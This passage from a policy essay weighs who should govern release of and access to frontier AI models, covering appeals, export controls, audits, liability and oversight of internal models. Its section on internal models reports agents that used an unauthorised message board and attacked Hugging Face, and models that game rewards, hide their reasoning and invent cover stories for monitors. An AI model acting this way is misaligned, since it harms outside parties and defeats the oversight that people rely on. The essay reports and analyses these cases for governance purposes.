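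### To whom can an excluded defender appeal?

A company that restricts a model also decides who benefits from it. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user reports losing approved access after more than a month because of a technical fault that OpenAI confirmed. The user had to verify their identity again, and the system then declared them ineligible. Support staff said they could not change the result. Another user reported the same problem. OpenAI's side of these cases is not public, and people whose access works have little reason to post. Still, a security consultant who loses access this way can lose contracts and has nobody outside the company to ask to review the decision.

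In principle the state is more accountable. Someone refused a licence by an American agency can usually demand reasons and go to court. Members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the June order within weeks, and voters can eventually replace the officials responsible. But Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on public notice and judicial review, so by using export controls the Commerce Department chose one of its least accountable powers.

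Informal pressure is even harder to challenge. The policy researcher Miles Brundage has criticised "fake-voluntary" regulation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly calls the administration's unpublished framework the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and says it was adopted without clear authority from Congress. It argues that the president now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when companies may release them.

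This probably overstates how many releases officials have controlled, but the criticism of the method is stronger. A licensing law would have to set out the standard and who could appeal. When a company agrees to a request because it fears the consequences of refusing, a court has no decision to review, and a competitor or customer harmed by the delay may never learn that officials asked for it. If companies can't safely refuse a voluntary scheme, it should have the same safeguards as a compulsory one.

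### Rivals who don't cooperate

A developer can't make its competitors take the same precautions. If Anthropic holds back a model and another company sells an equally capable one, Anthropic loses money but barely hinders attackers. Provos notes that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy distinguished between safeguards the company would adopt alone and stronger ones it thought needed action by the whole industry or governments. A law can solve this problem within one country because it makes every company bear the same cost at the same time.

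Neither the developer nor the state has much reach abroad. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China already has models with these hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. An American gate therefore can't keep them from the Chinese state for long. It might keep them from criminals for somewhat longer, until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Provos adds that a capability threshold would eventually have to cover foreign open-weight models, and that the government could enforce it only against people in the United States who distribute, host or sell them.

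However, the state can control chips, prosecute intruders and negotiate with Beijing, whereas a company can only refuse customers and try to stay ahead. These powers are reasons for the state to do more about rivals abroad, but they don't show that officials should approve each release at home. A slow domestic licence would delay American defenders without delaying Moonshot.

### What the leading developers want

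Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want binding rules. A few days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block or deter a release that presents unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment". The power would cover only four named kinds of risk. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage and concludes that Anthropic directly asked for what happened to it.

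This is half right. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop a model, and the government did stop one. But officials published no outside assessment and acted under export law, which was not written for reviewing AI releases. Anthropic responded that such a power needs a basis in statute and a fair, open procedure that relies on technical evidence. It also warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

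According to Provos, Anthropic's framework would let courts pause future releases, impose fines that rise with revenue and, in extreme cases, restrict models already on sale. A judge would be less likely than a cabinet secretary to act on a phone call from a competitor, and the company could present its evidence. But a court may need weeks to understand a technical dispute, so the framework would also need a way to handle emergencies.

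In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) lists OpenAI's main requests as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and required evaluations before deployment.

Its October blueprint, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, is mostly about defence. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. It wants public institutions to evaluate models before release, and governments to put advanced tools into defenders' hands. It would also have governments require four groups to secure the systems they control:

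- developers of frontier models
- services that host and run models
- organisations that offer models or AI applications to the public
- users

This approach has the advantage of being broader than a rule about releases. Duties on hosting services could cover a company that rents out access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that no gate at OpenAI or Anthropic can affect. The approach also moves part of the burden from OpenAI to its customers and companies that host competing models. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but Congress should ask how much it would require of OpenAI itself.

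When the two leading companies ask for regulation, they may be worried, trying to protect themselves from competitors, or both. The useful test of their motives is whether they still support a rule when someone else sets the threshold, chooses the evaluators and can reject their models.

### Ways to split the decision

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three ways to decide how freely people may use a model. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Regulators have authority but are slow, and their thresholds are crude. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body such as a national AI safety institute, which would publish its criteria and the evidence it needs. They also want different levels of access for different purposes, with open weights for weaker models but not for the strongest.

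An independent body would still need a law to give it authority, and someone would still have to run the gate. The table compares four designs that could meet these needs. Legislators could combine them.

| Design | The developer's part | The outside part | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum standards | Designs and runs the gate | A regulator says what the gate must achieve | Standards can become outdated |
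| Independent audit | Opens its models and records | Evaluators test the gate and report | Developers may pick lenient evaluators |
| Published admission criteria with appeal | Decides who gets vetted access | A panel can overturn a refusal | Attackers can study the criteria |
| Liability | Chooses its own precautions | Courts make it pay for harm | Payment comes after the damage |

A minimum standard works best if it specifies a result. For example, it might require that a hosted model above a certain hacking ability withstand attacks by experts with current tools for a set number of days, and that the host close abusive accounts promptly. The developer could then choose its own classifiers and improve them without asking permission. A law that required a particular type of classifier would preserve the methods of whichever company had advised the drafters.

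An audit's independence depends on how evaluators get their work. Under the September accord, each company hires its own auditor. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from the levy described above. It could also give AISI or CAISI a legal right to see a model, so that testing would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

Published admission criteria would deal with the complaint that companies choose private beneficiaries. A developer could say in advance how it weighs an applicant's identity, its security and the number of people who rely on it. It could promise an answer within two weeks, with reasons. A small panel including outsiders could hear appeals, and a faster route could serve victims of an attack in progress, which would have helped Hugging Face. The developer should keep its fraud detection methods secret, since an attacker would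 otherwise learn how to pass, but publishing its priorities, such as placing hospitals ahead of hobbyists, would help an attacker little.

Governments can help with this without choosing the users. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out government actions to support developers who give defenders privileged access. Officials could usefully confirm that an applicant really is a water company or a hospital, which developers can't easily check themselves. If officials went further and controlled the list of users, as they did with Mythos 5 in late June, the appeal panel would have to be independent of them too.

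Liability works better when it is fairly clear who should pay, as when a developer's own agents attack a company. It is harder to apply when a criminal jailbreaks a model, uses a scaffold that someone else wrote and enters through a flaw that the victim left open for a year, because a court has to divide the blame. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to a terrorist attack that uses AI. Liability could support the other designs if a developer that met the legal standard had a partial defence. Companies would then have a financial reason to meet the standard, and insurers would have a reason to check that they did.

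None of the four would stop a release in an emergency, so officials would probably also need the power to do that. A law could limit that power by requiring written reasons and ending the order automatically after, say, ten days unless a court extended it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this limit the government would have had to show a judge its evidence about halfway through.

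### Models that never leave the company

A developer's gate controls customers' access to a model, so it has no effect on what happens inside the company. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that the summer's incidents revealed a new policy problem because the models involved had not been released. Badly designed experiments led to attacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which experiments went wrong, though the figure doesn't show how many did any harm.

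The Hugging Face attack was larger than early accounts suggested. Slabe cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Meta has also disclosed a similar incident.

The gap may soon matter more. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Axios for a story published on 24 November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which are far more powerful than the public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

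Keeping a model inside the company would prevent customers from misusing it and would make its weights somewhat easier to protect than if partners ran copies. It would not stop the model from doing damage on its own. Mills's sources say that advanced models get better at cheating for rewards and sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. If so, monitoring becomes less reliable as models become more capable, and it may be the main control left inside a company. The accounts are anonymous, but they come from many people, and the July attack makes them easier to believe.

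Both companies accept part of the criticism. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release, including isolated environments during research and close monitoring when staff use a model.

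These controls cost money, and the company decides whether to keep paying for them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Customers don't see what that money buys. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework just as Astra approached the framework's most serious threshold. The changes may well have made the framework stricter, but a company that can revise its own limits at such a moment isn't really bound by them.

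Of the four designs, published admission criteria do not cover internal use, because they concern outside users. Minimum standards cover it only if the duties begin before release. SAFE AI is the only bill in Congress that would require government tests before internal use, while California asks for summaries of the risks. Auditors could cover internal models if the law let them see experiments in progress as well as finished products.

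Liability applies most directly, since the developer can't blame a customer. Slabe would go further and create a new corporate crime for preventable harm by AI agents. Executives might take the threat of prosecution more seriously than a $1 million fine, but the threat could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions by voluntarily searching old records, and under such a law the results could expose it to prosecution. The law would need to treat companies that search for and report incidents much more leniently than those that don't.

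Another approach is to regulate the company as a whole rather than wait for a model to reach the market. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed such a structure, whose rules could also cover how a developer protects its technical secrets and watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research. Either proposal would be more intrusive than a release licence. Inspectors would have to see unfinished work that competitors and foreign spies want, and a rule that slowed every experiment would also slow safety research.

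Internal oversight also brings back the state's conflict of interest. If the strongest hacking models stayed inside two or three companies and government inspectors were the only outsiders with access, intelligence agencies might be able to use them while hospitals and software maintainers could not. The inspectors would need to be separate from the agencies that want such tools, and someone would have to make sure the software flaws these models found reached the people who could fix them.
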